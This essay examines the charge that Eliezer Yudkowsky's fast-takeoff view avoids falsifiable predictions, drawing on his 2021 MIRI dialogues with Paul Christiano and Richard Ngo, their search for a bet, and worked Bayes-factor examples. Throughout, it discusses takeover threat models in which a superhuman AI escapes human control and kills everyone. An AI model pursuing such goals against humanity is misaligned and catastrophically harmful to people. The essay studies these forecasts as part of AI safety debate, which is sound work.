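# The charge that Eliezer Yudkowsky's fast-takeoff view avoids falsifiable predictions

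## The 2021 dialogues and the two views of AI takeoff

AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will take and how much warning it will give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, expects the transition to be very short, with little economic warning, and expects everyone to die as a result. Critics have complained that nobody can check this view until it is too late to matter, yet Yudkowsky has claimed past events as support for it. Two of them raised the complaint with him directly in a series of written conversations in late 2021.

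Yudkowsky writes on AI, decision theory and human rationality. He cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger advanced AI poses to human survival. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had already debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

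Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and later led its language model alignment team (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend). He was one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. In 2021 he left to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration in AI leads to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His 2021 disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what the world would look like in the period before very powerful AI.

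Richard Ngo had moved to OpenAI by the time the conversations were published, according to the introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work on it. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's general ideas about intelligence deserved as much confidence as Yudkowsky placed in them.

### Two paths for world output

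Yudkowsky stated his view most compactly in September 2021, while correcting a description of it. Christiano had written that, on the fast view, economic growth would accelerate from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no such acceleration at all. On his "mainline", the course of events he thought most likely, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", after which the AI turns the world into something worthless. (Christiano put actual growth at the time at 3 to 4%, but nothing turns on the difference.)

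Yudkowsky's picture rests on two beliefs. The first is that ordinary improvements in AI will barely show in economic statistics, because regulation and slow adoption limit their effect. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. The second is that AI will at some point cross a threshold of capability beyond which it no longer needs anyone's permission. His reasons for expecting this to happen abruptly include the comparison of chimpanzees with humans, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same. He also cited nuclear chain reactions, where two almost identical piles can behave very differently. If each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies away, and at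 1.001 it grows without outside help.

Christiano holds the rival view, slow or continuous takeoff, on which AI's impact grows gradually. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect. So years before anyone builds a system that could transform the world in a day, someone should have built one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would transform the world first. He thought most of the history of technology fitted this pattern, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

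He also tried to restate the disagreement as a question that both sides would agree how to settle. He predicted that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, and so on.) Yudkowsky disliked the phrasing but took the other side. He said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days may count as the first one-year doubling.

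Some invented figures show how far apart the paths are. Both start with world output at 100.

| Year | Slow takeoff: growth | Slow takeoff: output | Fast takeoff: growth | Fast takeoff: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 5% | 105 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 5% | 110 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 5% | 116 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 122 |
| 5 | 50% | 270 | 5% | 128 |
| 6 | 100% | 541 | world ends during the year | – |

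The two columns are the same in year 1. On the slow path, output then rises from 105 at the end of year 1 to 270 at the end of year 5, so it more than doubles in four years, before the one-year doubling of year 6 begins. On the fast path, output grows 5% a year and has risen by 28% in five years when the end comes. Doubling at that rate takes a little over 14 years, so nothing in the statistics would alarm anybody.

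"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's path, as the table suggests. In *Superintelligence*, the source of much of the vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling would be moderate on that scale. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which total output is one unit of human output plus AI output that triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, and takes the total from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the economy has roughly doubled over those four years too, and any growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This barely counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI output has gone from about 1%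 of human output to equal to it in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the one-year doubling would start from a total of only 1.5 units, the preceding four years would fall well short of a doubling, and an equally smooth curve would count as a fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched historical estimates of gross world product for fast takeoffs by Christiano's definition, meaning periods in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. Data for such remote times are sparse, but the economic record since then contains no jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects. This would not trouble him much, since he also expects output to stay on its trend until an AI disrupts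 it.

### The dialogues

In the autumn of 2021 MIRI opened several private channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited researchers from other organisations to argue with Yudkowsky there in writing. The researchers included Christiano, Ngo, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Soares moderated the exchanges between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

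The first of these, on 5 September, was about the difficulty of alignment. A second, on gains in AI capability, turned to what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, describes Ngo as sceptical of Yudkowsky's use of the concept of utility and as repeatedly returning to advance predictions, which are claims recorded before the outcome is known. The notes call the session frustrating because the two spent so much of it on how to reason and so little on AI, a complaint the participants had already made themselves.

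On 14 September, Yudkowsky read "Takeoff Speeds" at Ngo's request and typed his objections as he went. Christiano joined the channel that evening, and he and Yudkowsky argued until after midnight. Christiano opened by saying he thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on 2025.

MIRI (2021) published the transcript of that evening on its blog on 22 November. Rob Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* arranges the series in three parts. The first consists mostly of the sessions with Ngo and the one on "Takeoff Speeds". The second contains two more sessions on AI progress between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, separated by one between Shulman and Yudkowsky, and an essay in which Yudkowsky argues against estimating when advanced AI will arrive by comparison with biology. In the third, Ngo sets out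 his view of alignment and argues with Yudkowsky about scientific reasoning, and Christiano and Yudkowsky return to AI predictions. The final posts came out at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and several participants took questions from the public on 2 March.

The announcement of that event, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), calls the logs "almost entirely raw and unedited". The editors corrected typing errors and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and left out a few names on request, but cut nothing of substance. The logs are therefore an unusually good record of what each man was ready to say under questioning, but a poor guide to his considered position. Yudkowsky made a similar point in notes he added in November. He wrote that he had come with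 things he wanted to say while Ngo had come with questions, and that on rereading he saw his answers could look evasive. He also asked people to report that he gave a certain reply to a certain question, rather than summarise him with phrases like "Eliezer's main idea is".

### How evidence bears on a forecast

A claim is falsifiable if someone can name in advance an observation that would count against it. For example, a single black swan would refute "All swans are white." Forecasts about AI are rarely this easy to test, because most of them are probabilistic. A dry day, for instance, does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

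One can score the forecaster over many days. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain then scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and the forecaster with the lowest average does best. One can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration alone does not show insight, since anybody who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

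Neither method helps much with a handful of large and unrepeatable events. The Bayes factor is more useful here. It is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under the rival view. Suppose a result had a 60% chance under the slow view and 20% under the fast view, and it happened. The Bayes factor is 3 in favour of the slow view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now think the slow one three times as likely as the fast one, a probability of 75%. If the result had a 60% chance under both views, the factor would be 1 and nobody would have reason to change how likely they thought each view was, however impressive the event.

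A view can lose support without being refuted. Suppose one view gives each of ten outcomes a 10% probability, and its rival gives 60% to the outcome that occurs. The first view allowed for that outcome, but the evidence still favors its rival by six to one. An outcome counts heavily against a view that gave it a probability near zero. Yudkowsky's view comes close to ruling out a four-year doubling of world output with no catastrophe before it, while Christiano's leads one to expect it. An ordinary year of 3 or 4% growth would hardly favor either view.

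This arithmetic needs probabilities from before the event. A retrodiction, a theory's explanation of something already known, has none, and anyone who supplies them afterwards already knows the answer. Even an honest person may then choose numbers that favor their theory. This is why Christiano kept asking for bets. He and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one, about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

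### The two charges

Christiano and Ngo made the first charge in the dialogues. They said Yudkowsky treated events such as the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as support for his view and as embarrassments for other people's. Yet his view, they said, committed him to very few predictions that anyone could check before the end of the world. Their complaint concerns which outcomes his theory rules out and whether he named them in advance.

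The second charge is about Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In 2022 a pseudonymous essayist, Jotto999, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel each reviewed his past forecasts and argued that they did not justify heavy deference, which here means moving one's own estimate towards his because it is his, regardless of his argument. Many people who worry about AI had deferred to his estimates of the risk in this way. A poor record would be a reason to stop, but it would not show that the fast-takeoff view makes no testable predictions, since a forecast can be wrong only if it makes a definite claim.

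## Claiming credit for events one did not forecast

Near the end of his notes on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who falls for such an essay "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano objected that nobody could say this without making some kind of prediction themselves. The two then spent much of the next two hours looking for a prediction they disagreed about (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

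Christiano did not set out his complaint in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 surprised people who expected smooth progress, and he counts the surprise in favour of his own view.
2. To earn that credit, he must have said something beforehand about what he expected.
3. His view ruled out very little before the end of the world, so there was little he could have said.
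4. He has therefore not earned the credit.

None of this implies that Yudkowsky is wrong about the future. Christiano said he was fine with disagreeing even if they expected to observe the same things, but that Yudkowsky then should not claim that his worldview had made great predictions or that the opposing one had made bad ones. Christiano applied the same rule to himself. He guessed that progress at Go would look unremarkable on a graph of Elo (a rating scale for players) against time or research spending, but said he shouldn't get much credit because he already knew roughly what had happened.

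### The three surprises

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program from the same year, predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than its predecessors.

In Yudkowsky's view, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 were all cases in which a modest change in design greatly changed what the program could do. AlphaGo contained little that was new in AI, he wrote, but it broke the trend in Go performance. AlphaFold 2 shocked specialists whom the first AlphaFold had already shocked. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a whole range of abilities seemed to appear together. He expects the same to happen on a much larger scale at the end.

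Yudkowsky mostly accused followers of Robin Hanson, his opponent in 2008, of being surprised. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, with each invention giving others a starting point over decades or centuries, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky said that Hanson's hopes for smooth progress in Go, and for a rival program 90% as good as AlphaFold 2, "now stand refuted".

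Even if Yudkowsky is right about Hanson, the three programs don't necessarily count against Christiano, who published "Takeoff Speeds" two years after AlphaGo's victory and never claimed to share all of Hanson's expectations. Christiano said he found AlphaGo "very unsurprising" and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Both statements are weak evidence because he made them after the fact, as he more or less admitted, but the same is true of the claims on Yudkowsky's side.

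Hanson's failure does not show that Yudkowsky did well. Yudkowsky admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He explained that 2015 to 2020 had turned out "more Eliezerish" than he was, meaning that on a scale with Hanson towards one end and himself towards the other, events fell beyond his own position. He readily called this being wrong. His claim is coherent, since he could be wrong and still be closer than Hanson, but to check it we would need to know where each man had placed himself on the scale before 2015, and on which questions.

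Christiano also disputed that AlphaGo was much of a jump. Individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs, and DeepMind then used a large team and far more money. It is easier to improve something that people have spent little on, so he thought a curve that accounted for spending would have roughly predicted the result. He expected no such leap from transformative AI, because by then everyone would already be spending heavily. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and was not persuaded. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 20 September, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo. He asked how Yudkowsky imagined the graph of chess-engine quality over time, and whether neural networks made a noticeable jump in it.

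Christiano, Yudkowsky and other readers had a similar argument about GPT-3 in the comments beneath the transcript. One reader, Matthew Barnett, had plotted language models' scores on a standard test of how well they predict text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress, which he called "not a very shocking" discontinuity. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the score was beside the point because nobody could have used it to predict when a model would begin to learn tasks from a few examples or write useful programs. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. In his view, the abilities he cared about jumped, while gradualists pointed to some other quantity that had stayed smooth.

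Christiano argued that GPT-3 had surprised people because a trend continued where pessimists expected it to break. He therefore took it as evidence for steady trends, while Yudkowsky took it as evidence for sudden change. Both readings are reasonable after the fact, and neither man had recorded a probability that would let us choose between them.

### What each view permits and what it mandates

The charge depends on a distinction Yudkowsky drew between what a forecast mandates and what it permits. He called each side's forecast a "Prophecy", and said his own did not mandate "but sure does permit" a world-ending prototype with no predecessor that had contained 90% of the same technology and earned a trillion dollars. He thought this likely, especially if AI arrived soon, and suggested that much of Christiano's view consisted in ruling it out.

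A view mandates an outcome if the outcome's absence would count heavily against the view. A view that merely permits the outcome is also compatible with its absence. Christiano accepted this distinction but corrected the description of his view. He had no strong opinion about 90% of the technology, but it mattered to him that some earlier system could do practically the same thing more slowly.

If a trillion-dollar predecessor to world-ending AI appears, it will confirm Christiano's prediction but won't contradict Yudkowsky, who allowed for one. If the world ends without such a predecessor, Christiano will have been wrong, but no one will be alive to judge his prediction.

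Yudkowsky replied that he could not tell what Christiano's view ruled out either. When Christiano said that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped to design a chip would count, if the chip let people write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said the whole field would have to move twice as fast, and that its speed might then double again in six months, and again in three. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, held everything up. Christiano said he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that if human bottlenecks prevented the doubling, "I will have been wrong". He said his prediction would also be wrong if someone built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, in 2025.

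So Christiano could name outcomes that would refute his view, though they were nearly as remote as Yudkowsky's. For the near term, he mostly made positive predictions that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries and that investment would rise quickly.

Yudkowsky did make some commitments. Christiano described a period before the end in which companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI research and revenues were probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. This is the clearest exception to the third premise in the conversation, and it shows that his view did rule out something before doom. He immediately added that he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on, and asked what Christiano's view prohibited before that point. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no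 crazy stuff beforehand", so he could not say what it prohibited.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view should predict more than it did. If a strange prototype could go straight from doing nothing to ending the world, he argued, lesser prototypes should go straight from doing nothing to earning a fortune. Yudkowsky compared the prototype to an AI system that starts working only once somebody tells its builders about a particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the frontier, where the leading teams have already made the easy gains.

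Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 qualified, or whether it failed because it hadn't doubled world output. Christiano guessed that its economic value was small. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but not if an example chosen because it worked well returned ten times its cost. Their disagreement about AlphaFold 2 was mostly over whether to judge it by what it could do, which impressed Yudkowsky, or by how little it had earned.

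### The search for a bet

The first candidate was Nvidia's share price. Christiano expected Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers used, to underperform other companies with a stake in AI, because he thought competition would erode its profit margin. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, but said readers should still be impressed if Christiano beat the market, provided that he named the other companies in advance. Christiano agreed, on condition that Yudkowsky did not afterwards claim to have been proved right. Otherwise, he said, "it's just me vs the market".

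I think Christiano and Yudkowsky were both right, about different things. A share price is already a forecast backed by money, so anyone who beats it consistently has shown some skill, whatever Yudkowsky thinks. But if Yudkowsky simply accepts the market's estimate, Christiano's win shows that Christiano knows more about Nvidia than the market does, and it isn't evidence about takeoff in particular.

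Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer programs, looked more promising. Christiano expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of the research, with revenue climbing quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then doubling every year. He suspected that Yudkowsky's view amounted to "who knows, could be anything". If so, he thought, Yudkowsky ought to be surprised each time the boring thing happened.

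Yudkowsky more or less accepted the description. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and many programmers adopted it. He thought somebody might talk him into a bet in which Christiano took his own predicted curve and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Christiano didn't want this version because he would lose if Codex flopped, and only a big jump in value, not a flop, would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. He wanted an over/under bet, on whether a figure would come out above or below an agreed line.

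Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet on a jump. He said that if he had to, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex, but that the future is "notoriously hard to predict". Christiano replied, in what he called his strongest take, that anyone who later wants to say that events proved them right and took unreasonable people by surprise has to be able to "say something in advance".

Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential, that he himself should win if it looked jumpier, and that neither should win if it stagnated. Both men saw reasons why this was unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that programmers might take up Codex slowly even if its abilities jumped, and Yudkowsky added that competition could hold a company's earnings far below the value of what it produced. Income was the easiest thing to measure, but it might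 look smooth whichever of them was right.

Christiano now thought it was hard to find a test because Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would get in the way of the money. This ruled out most of the easy tests. Yudkowsky added that the world-ending system would also be the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano thought that idea was "bonkers" and would have loved to bet on it, but it didn't seem to imply much that they could check in advance. Asked whether it would be surprising if AI was a big deal in ten years and there was still no sign of the core, Yudkowsky said "Mildly but not too surprising". He could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in chatbot companions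 by then.

Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before doom, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, so they briefly seemed to have a bet. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and he said his model did not rule out 10% growth. But if AI had clearly caused the growth, he would be happy to say that events sounded much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

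The trouble with the bet was that Christiano would win as soon as the growth arrived, while Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. As Christiano put it, "you don't get to win until doom". A deadline would have let Yudkowsky win without the world ending, but Christiano had said only that the growth would come before the end, not when. A bet on 10% growth by 2035, say, would largely have tested how soon powerful AI arrives, and two people can agree about that while disagreeing completely about how abruptly it arrives.

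Christiano wanted some way for Yudkowsky to get credit before the end of the world, and Yudkowsky asked whether anything observable before then would sound like his view. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a sudden jump in some area people cared about, though Yudkowsky seemed to have reasons not to expect many of those. He also asked whether graphs of models' errors against their size would look distinctive as the models reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky did not commit to that, saying that the world-ending technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks and then do much better on tasks that few people were working on. They stopped for the night without settling on a prediction.

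Yudkowsky continued to weigh news for and against his view. In the later session between Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he posted a link on 19 October as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". On 3 November he brought up EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time. He evidently believed that evidence could arrive before the end and could favor either side. But he made both judgments after seeing the results, as Christiano had complained he tended to do.

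### Who owes a forecast

In the comment thread after publication, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if their forecasts turned out about equally good. He admitted that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers with surprisingly large effects, but he saw more evidence against it. Bets would correct for his own hindsight bias and for any failure to work out what Yudkowsky's view implied.

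Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might not disagree about the near future, since both would forecast the next few years by extending straight trend lines. Christiano allowed that this was possible, but said that Yudkowsky could not then come back in five years and point out how closely the world had matched his description. Yudkowsky also had a broader defence, that an endpoint can be predictable when the path is not.

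Yudkowsky also denied that he owed anyone a bet. He had said that AlphaGo surprised gradualists, based on what they had written beforehand, and he didn't think he had to retract this just because he had no bet ready for Christiano. He suggested that Christiano write down his own view of the next five years. Yudkowsky hoped to disagree with some of it, but Christiano would get credit for being right even if he didn't. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had earned credit by predicting that he could master Go, and Dario Amodei by predicting that simply making language models bigger would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither had needed Yudkowsky to bet against him.

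This reply answers part of the charge, since Hanson's words are enough to show whether AlphaGo surprised him. Yudkowsky's remark about people caught flatfooted strongly suggests that his own view did better, but Hanson's words are not enough to show that. Yudkowsky's examples don't help him much either, because he says Hassabis and Amodei deserve credit for committing themselves in advance.

Christiano had a different objection to writing a list. Suppose he named 20 things that might happen and two of them did. How would that help anyone decide whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky? Without probabilities, nobody can say whether two out of 20 is a good result. Even with them, an average score depends heavily on how hard the questions were, and he said he mostly didn't know what it meant to judge a forecaster on an absolute scale. He wanted Yudkowsky to say that something crazy had a 20%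 chance where he would say 5%. After five such questions with nothing crazy happening, he would "get a bayes point". (The Bayes factor would be 0.95/0.80 multiplied by itself five times, or about 2.4 in his favour.)

He was less sure that the exercise was worth the time. Perhaps they should agree to disagree, he wrote, in which case he had been wrong to claim "the epistemic high ground". He still thought there was an important asymmetry, because his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also produced forecasts about ordinary things, such as where AI profits would come from and how often trends would break. If Yudkowsky's view had no bearing on any near-term question, the answers to those questions could not support it. The thread did eventually produce the question behind their Olympiad bet.

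### How much a permissive view can gain or lose

Christiano argued that a gradualist should give any particular trend a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would. That difference alone is enough for a test. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradual view gives smooth progress an 80% chance in each of several areas, and a permissive view gives it 50%. Each smooth result then favours the gradual view by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and five of them favour it by a factor of about 10.5 (1.6 to the fifth power). A single jump would multiply that by 0.4 (0.2/0.5), reducing it to about 4.2.

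The last column of the table adds a bolder rival view, which more or less requires jumps and gives smooth progress a probability of only 20%. The figures are Bayes factors in favour of the gradual view, and they assume that the results are independent.

| Results | Against the permissive view (50% smooth) | Against the bold view (20% smooth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 smooth | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 smooth | 10.5 | 1,024 |
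| 5 smooth, 1 jump | 4.2 | 256 |
| 5 smooth, 3 jumps | 0.67 | 16 |

A permissive view is therefore falsifiable, but evidence against it builds up slowly. Someone who began by thinking the gradual and permissive views equally likely would still give the permissive one a 9% chance after five smooth results, and 19% after the jump. The same five results would almost rule out the bold view. But each jump multiplies the permissive view's odds by only 2.5, compared with 4 for the bold view. Yudkowsky's answers about Codex resemble the permissive view. They kept the evidence from counting heavily against him if nothing dramatic happened, but gave up most of the credit he could have claimed if something did.

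Christiano did a similar calculation with numbers closer to their actual probabilities. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, Christiano would gain a factor of 2 if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did. The eight questions would take years to resolve and would hardly change anyone's mind.

The arithmetic also depends on counting every result. Someone who counts AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as three jumps and ignores everything else will find the permissive view ahead by a factor of 2.5 cubed, or almost 16. Six smooth results would cancel that lead. Christiano attributed the disagreement to Yudkowsky spending too much time reading papers and press releases, where he was unlikely to come across smooth results.

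## Predicting an endpoint without predicting the path

Yudkowsky thinks a few facts about where AI will end up are easy to foresee, but most of the events on the way there are not. This is why he offered Christiano so few forecasts. In a later session, Ngo asked him whether he had predicted, around 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before it became as general as human intelligence. Yudkowsky said that no such predictions especially came to mind, and that on his model this was not something he was "supposed to know unless there is a rare flash of predictability".

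In his notes on "Takeoff Speeds", in his transcript with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that once things start to go badly wrong, his picture of society becomes less well defined and his picture of AI gets choppier for a time. It clears only "once you start to rise out of the atmosphere", where the region above the atmosphere stands for an AI far more capable than humanity. Yudkowsky is confident that such an AI would achieve its goals and that nobody would survive. He claims to know much less about who will build it, when and how they will do so, and what weaker systems will do first.

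People do often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. Whether this helps Yudkowsky depends on how they know.

### What the analogies support

MIRI's standard example is a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. A person who could predict them would play as well as it does. In the Elo rating system, which quantifies predictions of who will win, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, or 0.99 for a gap of 800 points.

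So someone can be nearly certain of the result without knowing any of the steps. But the 99% comes from ratings based on a great many earlier games, and no AI has a rating against humanity. The rules of chess also define winning, and Stockfish's programmers built it to win. Critics have asked whether all humans really form one player and all AIs the other, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning means killing the loser or just ending up with more. The chess example can't answer these questions, but it supports the conditional claim that if a vastly stronger player wants something incompatible with what we want, we should expect to lose.

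In physics, an endpoint can be predictable because every path leads to it. If you drop 20 grams of ice into 200 grams of water at 80°C, in a cup that loses no heat, nobody can predict where any molecule will go. But the water will end up at about 65°C, because energy is conserved and heat flows from hot to cold whichever way the molecules move. To argue in the same way about AI, Yudkowsky needs a reason why nearly every path leads to disaster. His reason is that almost any goal a very powerful AI might have would be fatal to us, but nobody has tested this thousands of times, as they have the conservation of energy.

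His defenders also point out that people could have used physics to predict that they would one day send a probe to the Moon long before they could predict the year or the design of the rocket. Birds had similarly shown that flight was possible. This reasoning needs only proof that something is possible and people who keep trying to do it. It works well for the claim that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, because brains show that such a thing can exist. It doesn't work for claims about what happens after AGI is built, just as foreseeing the aeroplane in 1850 gave nobody special knowledge of package holidays or the bombing of cities.

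### Timing and the missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky set out much of the case against predicting the path in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If the inventors could not predict their own breakthroughs, Yudkowsky argued, people who knew less had little chance of doing so. He thought people could sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a big development "whenever it happens", but could rarely forecast its date with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

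The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In later versions, 75% of students who were alone responded, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because people who hear it know that others know about the fire too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, and that experts would dispute every sign of it until a working AGI existed.

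That is a forecast about the path, and a widely accepted sign several years beforehand would refute it. But almost everyone expects experts to keep disagreeing about AI, so he would earn little credit over his rivals if the forecast came true.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky described asking a panel of eminent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. He concluded that anyone whose model can rule things out for the next ten years should have some weaker predictions about the next two.

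This rule doesn't quite apply to Yudkowsky. A reader explained why in a comment under the essay, using the example of a 20-sided die that someone rolls until it shows a 1. At every moment before the 1 appears, the expected wait is another 20 rolls. Still, the chance of a 1 within 90 rolls is 99% (1 − 0.95^90), so someone can coherently be sure of the endpoint and know nothing about the date. The panel, by contrast, had made a claim about the date. If AGI is impossible within ten years, it is also impossible within two, so whoever knows this ought to know something about the next two years.

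The die analogy supports Yudkowsky's argument only if we know that the die has a 1 on it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that it does. After 20 rolls without a 1, we should lower this to 26%, and after 60 rolls to 4%. A prediction with no deadline can therefore become less likely as time passes, if there was some chance of confirming it during that time. On Yudkowsky's view, the dangerous rolls don't start until AI is powerful enough to win against humanity, so the safe years before that are almost no evidence about the danger.

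### The argument against biological forecasts

Yudkowsky returned to timing in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It criticized a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy by Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in the dialogues. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, and when that much would be affordable. She put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about the dispute.

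Most of Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary conversation, which begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010, and concluded that strong AI would arrive then. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, close to his estimate, but strong AI did not arrive around 2010.

Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power they would need given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The power available keeps rising and the power required keeps falling, so the two lines must eventually cross, and he thinks this is enough to predict that AGI will arrive. But it doesn't give a date. If the available power doubles every two years and the requirement halves, the gap shrinks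 fourfold in that time. Even if we knew both of those rates, a requirement that could be anywhere from a thousand to a billion times today's available power would put the crossing anywhere from 10 to 30 years away.

He concluded from this that we should not expect even a great futurist to describe the future well overall, only to pick out "a few rare narrow aspects" that happen to be predictable. In his view, anyone who claims to know more, such as the date, should also be able to make some bold predictions about the nearer future.

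In the essay, a fictional Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky's own expectations must imply some median date, and asks why he doesn't owe near-term predictions as well. He answers that he has not tried to work out a median year, but concedes that this is no defence, since he must have some implicit view. Elsewhere he admits that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. He could fairly say that a hunch is a weaker claim than a calculation and needs less support, but then other people have little reason to adopt his hunch.

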